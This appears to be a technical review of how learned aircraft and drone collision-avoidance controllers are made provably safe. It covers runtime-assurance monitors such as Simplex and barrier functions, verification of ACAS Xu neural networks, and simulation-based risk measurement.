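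A correct detector can also receive a wrong position. Aircraft broadcast their positions compressed into 35 bits. The format divides the globe into zones and transmits only the position within a zone, so about 1,800 points on Earth share any one message. The receiver combines two kinds of message, based on slightly different zones, to find the right point. Dutle's group analysed the published decoding rules and found that a receiver could follow them and still place an aircraft hundreds of miles from its real position. The group worked out corrected requirements. Until a receiver applied them, DAIDALUS could have missed a conflict with a nearby aircraft even though all its theorems were true.

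### A learned choice among verified manoeuvres

DAIDALUS usually offers several ways out and leaves the choice to a remote pilot. Balachandran, Bajaj and colleagues gave this choice to a small neural network in *A Learning-Based Guidance Selection Mechanism for a Formally Verified Sense and Avoid*. The network takes in the other aircraft's relative position and velocity and chooses whether to change heading, ground speed, altitude or climb rate. DAIDALUS then works out the specific manoeuvre. Training rewarded the network for reaching the destination and penalised it for leaving the planned route and, more heavily, for losing well clear.

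The guarantee holds however the choice is made, because every manoeuvre the network can choose is free of conflict under DAIDALUS's assumptions. A badly trained network can waste time or battery, but it cannot pick a manoeuvre that leads to a collision while those assumptions hold. It decides only which safe manoeuvre best suits the mission. In preliminary simulations with one other aircraft, the network's choices were sensible. When the predicted miss distance was small, it preferred speed changes for most crossing angles but climbed or descended when the encounter was close to head-on, where no speed change would have helped.

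The guarantee for each manoeuvre assumes that the aircraft keeps to it. Balachandran and colleagues warn that an optimising selector may fail to converge. Suppose that the network chooses a right turn, switches to a left turn a second later, and keeps alternating. Each turn would resolve the conflict if the drone held it, but the drone ends up flying almost straight ahead and needs a larger turn as the distance shrinks. A 10-degree right turn is enough at 800 metres, but the drone needs 20 degrees at 400 metres and 42 degrees at 200 metres. Ruling this out requires a proof about the whole sequence of choices.

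### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, does make a promise about the whole sequence. It is the best-known form of runtime assurance, the approach in ASTM's F3269 standard. At each check, the system goes through these steps:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where that command would take the aircraft by the next check.
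3. If the predicted state lies in the safe set, the command goes through unchanged.
4. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over.
5. When a release condition holds, the learned controller gets control back.

The safe set contains the states from which the fallback can still prevent a violation. It is smaller than the set of states that break no rule. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything but cannot brake in time. The two drones are in a similar position after 17 seconds. They are still a legal 124 metres apart, but a sidestep then would take them past each other at only 58 metres.

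Let S be a set of states in which no state breaks the separation minimum, and suppose the fallback always leads from one state in S to another. The theorem is that an aircraft starting in S never breaks the minimum if the monitor checks before each action whether the next state would be in S, and uses the fallback whenever it would not.

The proof is by induction. The aircraft begins in S. If it is in S now, either the monitor passes the learned command, having checked that the next state is in S, or the fallback acts, and the next state is in S by the second property. The aircraft is therefore in S at the next step and, by the same reasoning, at every step after that, regardless of how the learned controller works.

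A popular and seemingly simpler method is to look a few seconds ahead along the learned controller's path and switch when that path breaks the separation minimum. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that this method can fail. In its counterexample, the learned controller moves from the starting state to a middle state that breaks no rule, but from there both controllers lead to a violation. Looking farther ahead does not solve the problem in general, because the stretch over which a violation is already unavoidable could be longer still. With the two drones, a monitor that looks three seconds ahead would first detect the loss of separation at 14.6 seconds, and the sidestep would then give a miss distance of 81 metres. In simulations of vehicles following a leader, Miller and colleagues often found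 scenarios in which lookahead monitors allowed violations.

Switching at the edge of the safe set avoids such failures but can override a good controller unnecessarily. The learned controller might have been able to escape a state that the fallback could not handle, for example by climbing, and the monitor would still have overridden it. Miller and colleagues tried to reduce these unnecessary overrides by training a network to do the switching. The network often kept the untrusted controller in control more than 50% longer than the lookahead methods did, with no violations in the scenarios tested. They also proved that the best switching policy under their penalties is safe whenever a safe policy exists. But training may not find that policy, so the trained network itself needs checking, which Simplex was meant to make unnecessary.

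The system also needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. An unlatched system returns it as soon as the aircraft is back inside the safe set. A drone might be back inside one second into its sidestep, and the learned controller could then steer it towards the other drone again, so control would flip back and forth. A latched system waits until a separate condition is met, such as the other drone being at least 100 metres behind, which happens at 22.5 seconds in this example.

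### A machine-checked version

Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, formalized the Simplex argument in PVS. A real monitor works from samples, so their version lets the untrusted controller run for up to a fixed time, τ, between checks. To apply the theorem to a particular aircraft, an engineer must prove three things. First, the aircraft starts out safe. Second, whatever the untrusted controller does between checks, the aircraft stays safe, and if the monitor finds its condition violated at the next check, the aircraft is in a state that the fallback can handle. Third, from any such state, the fallback keeps the aircraft safe for as long as it runs.

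PVS has checked that these three facts imply safety. The neural network appears in the second fact only as a black box, but the worked examples assume a known upper limit on the aircraft's speed under the network's control. Without that limit, the aircraft could cover any distance between two checks. The airframe or a trusted low-level controller has to enforce the limit.

One of their examples is a sidestep by a drone that meets another head-on, as it might in a street between tall buildings. The fallback keeps the forward speed and accelerates sideways at a rate A until the drones are a distance D apart laterally. The untrusted controller may fly as long as the forward gap is greater than

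D + 2V × (τ + √(2D ÷ A))

where V is the top speed of each drone. The square root is the time it takes to cover the distance D sideways from a standing start. With D = 100 metres, V = 20 metres a second, checks every second and a sideways acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the limit is 100 + 40 × (1 + 10) = 540 metres. The two drones would reach it after 6.5 seconds. That is well before the 10.6 seconds calculated earlier, because this formula lets the sidestep build up speed gradually, gives no credit for the 30 metres of offset and allows for the gap between checks.

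In an example with one drone following another, Slagel and colleagues could complete the proof only after limiting the time between checks. The limit depends on the drones' speeds and available braking. Without the proof, a designer might have missed this requirement, chosen a sampling rate for convenience, and built a monitor whose logic looked right but which checked too infrequently.

### Where the work goes

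The proof does not involve the network's weights, so engineers can complete it without verifying the learned controller and can retrain the network without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues point out this advantage, but they describe runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence, not as a substitute for having some confidence in the primary controller.

Most of the difficulty is in making the theorem's conditions hold. The monitor relies on assumptions about how its own aircraft will move, where each aircraft is, how quickly its command will take effect and what the other aircraft will do. The table shows the effect of changing these assumptions one at a time in the drone example.

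| Assumption | Original value | Changed value | Latest start of the sidestep |
|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | | | 10.6 seconds |
| Dynamics | Sidestep at 10 metres a second | 7 metres a second | 7.6 seconds |
| Delay | Drone responds at once | Responds after 2 seconds | 8.6 seconds |
| Behaviour of the other drone | Holds 20 metres a second | Flies at 25 metres a second | 8.7 seconds |
| Sensing | Exact positions | Relative position wrong by up to 84 metres in each direction | At once |

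If the sidestep is slower than the designer assumed and the monitor waits until 10.6 seconds, the drones pass 94 metres apart. A designer could protect against this by assuming 7 metres a second. But if the designer allows for the changes in dynamics, delay and the other drone's speed together, the sidestep must start by 3.7 seconds, so the fallback would take over while the learned controller still had plenty of time to resolve the conflict itself.

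Position errors reduce the safety margin most, because they both lengthen the sidestep and shorten the time available for it. If the relative position could be wrong by 84 metres in each direction, a path that seems to lie 30 metres to the left might lie 54 metres to the right. The first drone then needs a sidestep of 54 + 100 = 154 metres, which takes 15.4 seconds. The forward gap might also be only 716 metres. Since the sideways offset could now be zero, separation could be lost when that gap falls to 100 metres, again in about 15.4 seconds, so the fallback must act at once. With any larger error, the encounter would begin outside the safe set, where the theorem doesn't guarantee separation.

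*Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS*, by Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle, describes a method NASA has added to DAIDALUS to deal with such errors. The program can take in the expected errors in position and velocity for each aircraft. Its calculation then reflects the uncertainty in the measurements more accurately, as long as the stated errors are right. A receiver misled by a false satellite signal, for example, could report a bad position with a small expected error.

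A single operator has the least control over the assumption about how others behave. If both drones sidestep to their own right, they move apart twice as fast. But an offset error of more than 30 metres could lead one drone to calculate that the other's path lies on its right, and it would sidestep to the left. Both would then drift the same way, and the gap between their paths would stay at 30 metres. Each drone's proof had assumed that the other would fly straight. TCAS prevents this by exchanging messages between aircraft. A safety layer for drones needs either a similar exchange or a proof that allows for every manoeuvre the other drone might make. The second option makes the safe set much smaller.

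### Fallbacks that nobody has verified

For many aircraft at once, even the fallback controller is hard to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that doesn't require this verification. The fallback controller can be a neural network too, and is allowed to make mistakes. At each step, it proposes a complete escape plan that begins with the learned controller's next command, and a monitor simulates the plan. If the plan stays safe to the end, and would stay safe forever with its last command repeated, the monitor stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan fails this check or the simulation takes too long, the monitor discards it and follows the plan it stored earlier.

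The aircraft therefore always has a complete plan that has passed the check. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the aircraft stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, provided that it starts with such a plan and the monitor never accepts a bad plan. They also prove that the learned controller stays in charge the whole time if it never gives a command from which recovery is impossible and both the fallback and the monitor are as good as they can be. This second theorem is needed because a monitor could satisfy the safety theorem by rejecting everything.

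In the hardest test of Black-Box Simplex, 15 simulated F-16s started evenly spaced around a circle 90,000 feet (about 27 kilometres) across and headed for the opposite side. The fallback used neural networks that imitate ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu's designers had mainly analysed encounters between two aircraft, and when the networks ran without the monitor, two of the 15 collided. With Black-Box Simplex, all 15 crossed, in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed. The closest pair came within 1,500.5 feet of each other, just above the required minimum of 1,500 feet.

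The monitor can also divert aircraft less than the networks it supervises. In a case with four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but made the aircraft take wide detours, keeping them at least 5,342 feet apart. Under Black-Box Simplex, the aircraft flew closer to their direct routes, and the smallest distance between them was 1,600 feet.

A margin of half a foot is possible only because the simulated aircraft did exactly what the monitor's own simulation predicted. In real flight, ordinary position errors would be much larger than that. The monitor followed only one predicted future for the F-16s. Mehmood and colleagues did study uncertainty, but with seven simple robots moving in two dimensions. For the robots, the monitor calculated every position each one might reach, and that range widened as the plan went on.

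Speed is also a problem. On a laptop, the F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. Checking a 60-second plan for 15 aircraft one after another would therefore take about 16 seconds, but the monitor decides every two seconds. Faster code or parallel processors could close the gap. Until then, the aircraft would remain safe on their stored plans but might make little progress, since the initial plan was to fly in circles forever.

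The 15-aircraft result also does not address uncertainty about what other aircraft will do, because one monitor checks and commands the whole group. In a city, the drones would belong to different companies, and there might be no single monitor with authority over all of them.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Simplex leaves the learned controller alone until the last moment and then overrides it completely. A control barrier function allows a gentler correction. It is a function h of the aircraft's state that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it, so it measures the remaining margin. When the monitor works in steps, each command has to satisfy

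h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

where γ is a number above 0 and at most 1. The margin may shrink at each step, but only by the fraction γ of what is left, so a margin that starts out positive can never become negative. Hobbs and colleagues give the equivalent for continuous time, in which h may fall only at a rate that itself drops to zero at the edge of the safe set. If a command breaks the condition, an optimiser finds the nearest command that satisfies it. A barrier function used this way is an action filter.

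For the two drones, h can be the time left before the sidestep has to start. It begins at 10.6 seconds and falls by one second for every second of straight flight. With a check every second, γ determines when the filter first acts.

| γ | Margin needed to allow another second of straight flight | First correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 seconds | After 1 second |
| 0.2 | 5 seconds | After 6 seconds |
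| 0.5 | 2 seconds | After 9 seconds |
| 1 | 1 second | After 10 seconds |

With γ = 1, the condition only requires the next state to be in the safe set, which is the Simplex check. Smaller values of γ make corrections earlier but milder. With γ = 0.2, the first correction is a sideways drift of about 0.7 metres per second, compared with the full 10 metres per second of the emergency sidestep. The milder correction is easier on the aircraft and its cargo, but it begins while the learned controller may still be carrying out a good plan.

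Finding the safe set is no easier with the formula, and Hobbs and colleagues call it the key challenge of the method. The aircraft must also have a command available that satisfies the condition in every state inside the set. A sidestep limited to 10 metres a second is enough here, but with a second drone approaching on the right, one condition might require a move to the right and the other a move to the left. The plain distance between two drones is often a poor choice of h, because a command to accelerate does not change the distance immediately, so the filter could not distinguish a good command from a bad one. Researchers have since tried barrier functions on learned drone policies and on an F-16.

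### Letting the two layers exchange information

In all these designs, the safety layer has little interaction with the learned controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets information pass in both directions. When the learned layer proposes something unsafe, the safety layer first reports which limit the proposal would break and requests another. The fallback acts only if the second proposal also fails. For the drones, the monitor could request another 70 metres of sideways room, and the network might find a route that also avoided a building. The second proposal has to pass the same check, so safety is not reduced, but the exchange has to finish before the sidestep is due.

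The other direction is more controversial because it lets a verified layer use the output of an unverified one. In Bansal and colleagues' application, a safety layer brakes a car for obstacles that its learned vision misses. The older safety layer braked for anything in view, including obstacles in the next lane. The new one uses the learned system's estimate of the lane markings to decide which obstacles matter. Bansal and colleagues prove that this preserves the original guarantee if the output used by the safety layer and the protected function do not depend on each other. They also prove that using output from an earlier stage on which the protected function depends breaks the guarantee, because one fault could then defeat both layers.

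The new design is less safe than the older one when lane detection and obstacle detection both fail. Suppose that a lane fault leads to an unsafe action 10% of the time and an obstacle fault 50% of the time, and that a lane fault misleads the safety layer 40% of the time. With both faults, the chance of an unsafe action is 55% with no safety layer, 10% with the older design and 28% with the new one. Bansal and colleagues accept this because the older design gave no guarantee for that case either. Their definition of independence is also fairly weak. Neither function may feed the other, but both may use the same camera or the same early stages of a network, where a single fault could affect both.

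The design was tested only on simulated cars. Its guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still, so it cannot be transferred directly to aircraft that approach each other at 40 metres a second. The rule about what the safety layer may borrow from the learned system does apply to aircraft. If a learned vision system finds the other drones for the network, the safety layer should not rely on it to find them too.

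### A proven controller with imperfect data

In *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues built a safety controller for a 2016 version of ACAS X and tested what happens when the assumptions behind its proof fail. ACAS X balances safety against the number of alerts, and an earlier analysis had found situations in which following the system's advice could lead a pilot into a collision, although safe advice was available.

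The safety controller has a library of seven plans, such as an instruction to descend at 1,500 feet a minute followed by one to descend at 2,500. It sorts situations by how much time remains to act. In a "safeable" state, it can wait until the next check and still have a plan that works. In a "critical" state, a plan works only if it begins now. In an "unsafe" state, no plan in the library is guaranteed to work, so the controller picks the one with the largest worst-case vertical distance between the aircraft. The calculations allow for a pilot who takes five seconds to respond and then climbs or descends at any rate within set limits. Kouskoulas and colleagues checked the underlying proofs with Coq, another program for verifying mathematics.

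They then simulated encounters that passed through the situations where ACAS X had given bad advice. They counted a near mid-air collision when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. When the sensor errors matched the assumptions of the proof, the safety controller prevented every near mid-air collision.

The safety controller was next tested on the noisy output of ACAS X's own tracking system, while it still assumed perfect data. In one encounter, the true horizontal distance fell from 600 to 500 feet within a few seconds, while the tracker's estimate rose from 50 to 800 feet. ACAS X alone had a near mid-air collision in about 90% of these deliberately dangerous encounters, compared with about 45% when the safety controller influenced its choice of advice. The safety controller did better still without ACAS X's logic.

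The safety controller halved the rate of near mid-air collisions in the worst cases, but the proof had implied a rate of zero. The benefit was much smaller in ordinary traffic. Across 500,000 encounters resembling typical US traffic, with the same unexpected noise, adding the controller cut the chance of a near mid-air collision by 3.6%, from 1.69 to 1.63 in 10,000, because the dangerous situations it was built for seldom arose. After seeing the results, the developers of ACAS X made the tracking more stable in later versions.

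## Proofs about neural networks that give avoidance advice

A fixed layer matters less if engineers can verify the learned controller itself. Researchers have tried hardest to verify neural networks that imitate ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. These networks are favourable candidates for verification because they are small, deal with one other aircraft at a time, and copy a table that already holds the intended answers.

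### How ACAS X gets its advice

Instead of writing rules, as they had for TCAS, the engineers behind ACAS X wrote down the problem and had a computer work out what to do in every situation. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the problem as a Markov decision process, which has four parts:

- States: for vertical advice, these combine the height difference, both climb rates, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.
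- Actions: the possible advisories, including none.
- Transitions: the probability of each next state. The model assumes that the other aircraft accelerates at random and that the pilot's delay varies.
- Costs: a collision costs a great deal. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory costs a little.

The computer starts from the moment the aircraft meet and works backwards. For each state and action, it calculates

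cost of the action = immediate cost + average cost of the best action in each possible next state

Suppose, with invented figures, that the penalty is 1,000 points for a collision and 5 for an advisory. One second before the aircraft meet, the chance of collision is 2% with no advisory and 0.5% with a climb. The average penalty is then 20 points with no advisory and 5 + 5 = 10 with a climb, so the table entry is a climb. Suppose also that a second earlier, there is only a 30% chance of reaching that state and no danger otherwise. The average penalty for waiting is 30% of 10, or 3 points, which is less than the 5 for an immediate advisory, so the table entry is no advisory.

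In flight, the system looks up the cost of each action and picks the action with the lowest cost. If the tracker's estimate of the other aircraft's position is uncertain, the system averages the costs over the likely positions. It also adds costs during the flight, for example to discourage a descent near the ground.

The results can look odd. In an illustrative table from Katz and colleagues, the best action just before some unavoidable collisions is to do nothing, because neither a climb nor a descent would help and an advisory would only add to the penalty.

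The ACAS X table describes only two aircraft, so when several are close, the system looks up each one separately. It then finds the worst result of each action across all of them and picks the action whose worst result is least bad.

### Whether the table counts as learned

The FAA attributes the risk models in ACAS X to machine learning, but according to Katz and colleagues, statistical learning mainly helped to build and test the system. Engineers fitted models of typical encounters to nine months of US radar tracks and used other statistical models to tune the cost function. The advice comes from solving a mathematical problem that people specified. Repeating the calculation would give essentially the same table, whereas two training runs of a neural network usually give different weights.

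ACAS X is therefore not a learned controller in the sense used for the delivery drones. But like the drones' controllers, it behaves as it does because it trades off safety against other goals, not because it follows written rules, so "non-learned" describes it only roughly.

For verification, it matters more that the table is finite, because a program can check every entry even though no person could read them all. VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source system modelled on ACAS X, has 36.4 million states with nine scores each. Hand-written rules are not always easier to predict. Katz and colleagues report that even small changes to TCAS could affect collision risk and alert rates in ways that required extensive analysis.

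### What Reluplex proved

The table for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate an early version of the table. Together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes, but they replace the table with a learned system.

Testers had put the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but distances, angles and speeds vary continuously, so a wrong answer could lie between any two tests. *Reluplex* (Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a program that can rule out such errors for some questions. Each neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Once we fix which of the two each neuron does, the rest is ordinary linear algebra. But each network has 300 neurons, so there are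 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

Reluplex searches for an input that breaks a stated property. It first allows neurons' outputs not to match their inputs, then repairs the mismatches one by one. It examines a neuron's two cases separately only if that neuron keeps needing repair. If the search rules out every case, the property holds for all inputs in the region.

Guy Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. Later accounts sometimes say that they proved all ten, but the results were mixed.

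| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| With an aircraft directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both held on all 42 networks checked |
| With a distant and much slower aircraft, "clear of conflict" gets a good enough score | Held on 41 networks, no answer in time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Failed on 35 of 36 networks |
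| With an aircraft close by and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Held on the one network checked |
| With a large height difference, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer in time |
| With a large height difference and after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Failed on the one network checked |
| Three other checks of consistent advice | All held, on one network each |

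The team judged the 35 failures acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The failure after "weak left" was a real mismatch with the table, and the team planned to retrain the network. Proving the property about a distant, slower aircraft took about four and a half days of computing on the 41 networks where it held. The program used ordinary computer arithmetic, with checks on rounding errors but no guarantee against them.

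### From one answer to a whole flight

Each of the ten properties concerns a single answer from a network. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties sanity checks. A network could correctly advise "strong right" now and still cause a collision by changing its advice a second later. Ruling this out requires closed-loop verification, in which the proof covers the aircraft's motion as well as the network's advice.

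Julian and Kochenderfer divided the possible encounters into small cells. For each cell, a verification program found every advisory the network might give anywhere inside it. They then calculated all the cells the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeated the process. If the set of reachable cells stops changing and contains no near mid-air collision, the system is safe under the assumptions. If it contains one, the danger may be real, or it may appear only because the method deliberately includes more possibilities than could occur.

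They applied this to VerticalCAS and to HorizontalCAS, a similar open-source system that advises turns. A near mid-air collision meant passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically (about 150 and 30 metres). The vertical networks agreed with their table only 94.9% of the time, but they were still provably safe against an aircraft in level flight, with the two aircraft at least 390 feet apart in height when they met.

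The proof held under fairly large departures from the assumed vertical acceleration, but it failed when the pilot responded three seconds late. The network would reverse its advice, and the pilot would then follow the older instruction, so the aircraft could weave up and down until it reached the other one. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the proof by adding a short written rule that blocked a second reversal, which made the learned component verifiable without a separate fallback controller.

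The networks that advise turns were harder to verify. When the advised aircraft flew at a fixed 200 feet per second and the other at a fixed 185, the proof guaranteed a separation of 1,046 feet. It assumed that the advised aircraft turned exactly as instructed and the other flew straight, and it no longer held if either departed slightly from this. Retraining the networks to alert more readily allowed slightly larger departures. But the method could not prove safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed, or with position errors of up to 5% of the distance between them.

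Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the 45 ACAS Xu networks over their full range of speeds. They rounded the position, heading and speeds before giving them to the networks, which left a finite number of inputs to try. They then worked backwards from states within 500 feet of the other aircraft to see whether any normal starting point could lead there. They assumed conditions favorable to the system, with perfect sensors, immediate compliance with its advice, and another aircraft that never turned.

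The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and replaying the encounters without rounding confirmed that the original networks failed too. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the other's path when the network turned it back. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. The switch came as the measured angle to the other aircraft jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values describe the same direction, but they are very different inputs to a network.

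Bak and Tran proved safety only when the aircraft itself flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second (about 590 to 710 knots), and only for the rounded version. The networks also passed the method's check at the two fixed speeds that Julian and Kochenderfer had used, but those speeds left out the encounters where these networks fail.

Random simulation would have made the networks look safer. In batches of 1.5 million encounters, Bak and Tran found about 17 collisions per batch when the aircraft were at the same height. When the aircraft were also approaching each other in height, most batches contained none. In the same-height simulations, no collisions occurred when the aircraft steered by the networks flew faster than 452 feet a second, but the backward search found a same-height collision with that aircraft flying at 882 feet a second. A system can reduce total collisions and still cause some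 that would not otherwise have happened.

It is unclear from these results whether the table or its compression was at fault, because Bak and Tran did not run the same search on the table. Either way, the networks had passed several of the Reluplex checks, and following their advice could still lead to a collision.

### A small network trained by trial and error

The ACAS Xu networks learned from a table, whereas the drone controllers learn from experience in a simulator. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues tested a simulator-trained controller at Johns Hopkins University. It had just two hidden layers of 16 neurons each and learned to play a simple two-dimensional game through reinforcement learning.

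In the game, two aircraft fly towards each other at the same constant horizontal speed, and each can accelerate up or down. One tries to intercept the other, which can accelerate slightly harder and tries to escape with as little change in height as possible.

The researchers used the safety controller's method of sorting states, described earlier, because they had no table of correct answers. A state is critical if the aircraft can still escape any manoeuvre by its pursuer but must act now. If the network acts correctly in every critical state, the aircraft will never collide. The limits on each aircraft's acceleration determine which actions are correct.

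The researchers divided the possible encounters into 23.2 million cells, by relative height, relative vertical speed and time until the aircraft met horizontally. Only the 185,000 critical cells, less than 1% of the total, needed checking. A solver proved that the network acted correctly in 21,400 of these, or about 12%. In more than 90% of the others, it found an example of the network failing the test.

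In random trials, only 9.9% of encounters entered a critical cell, so a short series of tests could easily have made this network look good. Not every failure would mean a collision, since a real aircraft might not pursue so cleverly. But the network had not learned to keep an escape open, even in a game with only three dimensions.

The same test could run in flight as a Simplex monitor, which would need to check only the current cell. It would protect the aircraft even in the 88% of critical cells where the proof about the network did not succeed, as long as the other aircraft stayed within the assumed limits.

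### A network with a table of corrections

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, took a different approach at the German Aerospace Center. They accepted that a network would make mistakes and stored the correct answer for each one. Their "Safety Net" works as follows:

1. Train a network to give the table's best advisory.
2. Run it on every point in the table.
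3. Put every point where it is wrong into a smaller correcting table.
4. In flight, round the situation to the nearest point and look there first. If the point is missing, use the network's answer.

The combined system agrees with the original table at every point, however badly the training went. A worse network needs a longer list of corrections. The designers do not need to test how well the network generalises, because they have already tried every point it will ever receive.

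Christensen and colleagues compared networks with two to seven hidden layers, 25 to 200 neurons per layer and three kinds of neuron. They trained each design five times. The best designs had three to five layers of about 50 to 100 neurons and used the same simple kind of neuron as the ACAS Xu networks. Training the networks only to pick the best advisory, rather than to reproduce the score of every option, also helped.

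The final systems covered HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. A mebibyte (MiB) is about 5% larger than a megabyte (MB).

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, with 3 layers of 100 neurons | 9, with 5 layers of 100 neurons |
| Points in the table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Average agreement with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correcting table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
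| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

At those rates, the correcting tables hold about 7,500 horizontal and 810,000 vertical exceptions. Producing an answer took less than a ten-thousandth of a second on a desktop processor, and ACAS X needs only one answer per second.

Christensen and colleagues report that the Safety Nets reduce memory use by almost three orders of magnitude for the horizontal system and slightly more than one for the vertical. Both figures are relative to the 4 GiB needed to run an already heavily reduced version of the real ACAS X table, not to the simplified tables that the Safety Nets replace. Julian and Kochenderfer gave the sizes of those simplified tables as 40.6 MB for the horizontal system and 1.22 GB for the vertical, so the savings relative to them are roughly eightfold and fivefold.

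Even that comparison favors the Safety Nets, because the original tables store a score for every option, while the Safety Nets return only the best one. A plain list that stores the best advisory for each point in one byte would take about 2 MB for the horizontal system and 36 MB for the vertical, less than the finished Safety Nets in both cases. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB, somewhat smaller than the plain list. The study is therefore better evidence that the method can guarantee correct answers than that it saves memory.

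In flight, ACAS X uses the scores to allow for uncertainty in position and to weigh several aircraft against each other. A system that returns only the best advisory for one aircraft cannot do either in the same way.

The guarantee applies only at the grid points. HorizontalCAS has points at distances of 2,000 and 3,000 feet, so an aircraft 2,400 feet away gets the advice for 2,000. The grid's directions are 9 degrees apart. ACAS X blends the scores of neighbouring points, so its advice between them may differ. Where the table gives bad advice, the Safety Net repeats it. Bak and Tran's method might help, because rounding the inputs leaves a finite number of cases to check for collisions over a whole flight.

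An earlier version, published by Damour and colleagues in 2021, gave a stronger guarantee over a narrower range. They divided the horizontal encounters into 304,000 boxes and used verification programs to check whether the network gave only advice consistent with the table throughout each box. Boxes that failed went into the correcting table. The check covered the space between grid points, but only for two fixed speeds and for aircraft with no time left before losing vertical separation. The networks agreed with the table in about 95% of cases and took up 122 to 218 MB, while the corrections needed less than 0.2 MB.

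The German study covers more situations, but far fewer than a real ACAS X. Its horizontal system fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet a second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of the system that now has 53,792 states would need about 1.2 billion to cover the full range for unmanned aircraft. They present the work as a demonstration of the method and warn against using its sizes to predict those of a certified product.

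### Larger networks and the missing answers

Verification programs have improved since Reluplex. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest whose test problems still include the ACAS Xu networks, along with an image classifier with 138 million parameters. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) is therefore too sweeping in claiming that formal verification is computationally intractable beyond a few thousand neurons.

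But for the large classifier, the organisers ask only whether small changes to the pixels of a given picture can change its label. The contest includes transformers, the kind of network behind one of the speed-advisory systems described earlier, but only much smaller versions with two or three layers. One problem does concern a whole flight, and the task is to determine whether a network keeps a simulated drone stable. The problem's designers made this manageable by replacing the drone's equations of motion with another small neural network. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and give only 10 for a right one, which reflects how much harm a false proof could do.

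In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that direct verification of very large models faces severe problems of scale and specification. They recommend a Simplex arrangement around the model. The paper is a research agenda and reports no test of the idea on aircraft. The networks that choose a drone's speed can also be far smaller than the models they discuss, so scale may not be the main obstacle.

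For those drones, specifying correct behavior is the harder problem. The German method works because a complete table of right answers existed before anyone trained a network. A controller that learned by trial and error in dense traffic has no such table, and building one quickly becomes impossible as aircraft are added. Each HorizontalCAS network covers 53,792 combinations of distance and direction for one other aircraft. The same grid would have 2.9 billion combinations for two other aircraft and about 156 trillion for three. ACAS X avoids this by treating aircraft one at a time, but the best response to each aircraft may not be the best response to all of them together.

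The Johns Hopkins test shows that a specification can be a requirement never to give up the last guaranteed escape, rather than a table. In dense traffic, checking that requirement means knowing the states from which every aircraft can still escape. A runtime monitor needs the same safe set, so verifying the network directly would still leave engineers with the hardest part of building a fixed layer. They would also have to check the network's answer in every state before the flight, whereas a monitor checks only the commands the network actually gives.

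## Simulated encounters: measuring how much collision risk a layer removes

TCAS and ACAS X each fail in some encounters, and the evidence that they reduce collision risk comes largely from simulation. Engineers generate millions of dangerous encounters, run each one with and without the system, and compare how many end in a near mid-air collision, defined as a pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

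### Building the encounters

Recorded flights contain too few dangerous encounters to measure how much collision risk a layer removes. Even the more than 12 million flight hours of radar data used in EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) did not contain enough. Engineers therefore use the recordings to build an encounter model, a statistical description from which a computer can generate as many new encounters as they need. According to Katz and colleagues, such a model often consists of two Bayesian networks, which are sets of linked probability tables. For instance, a table might give the chance that an aircraft is climbing, given its altitude and the type of airspace.

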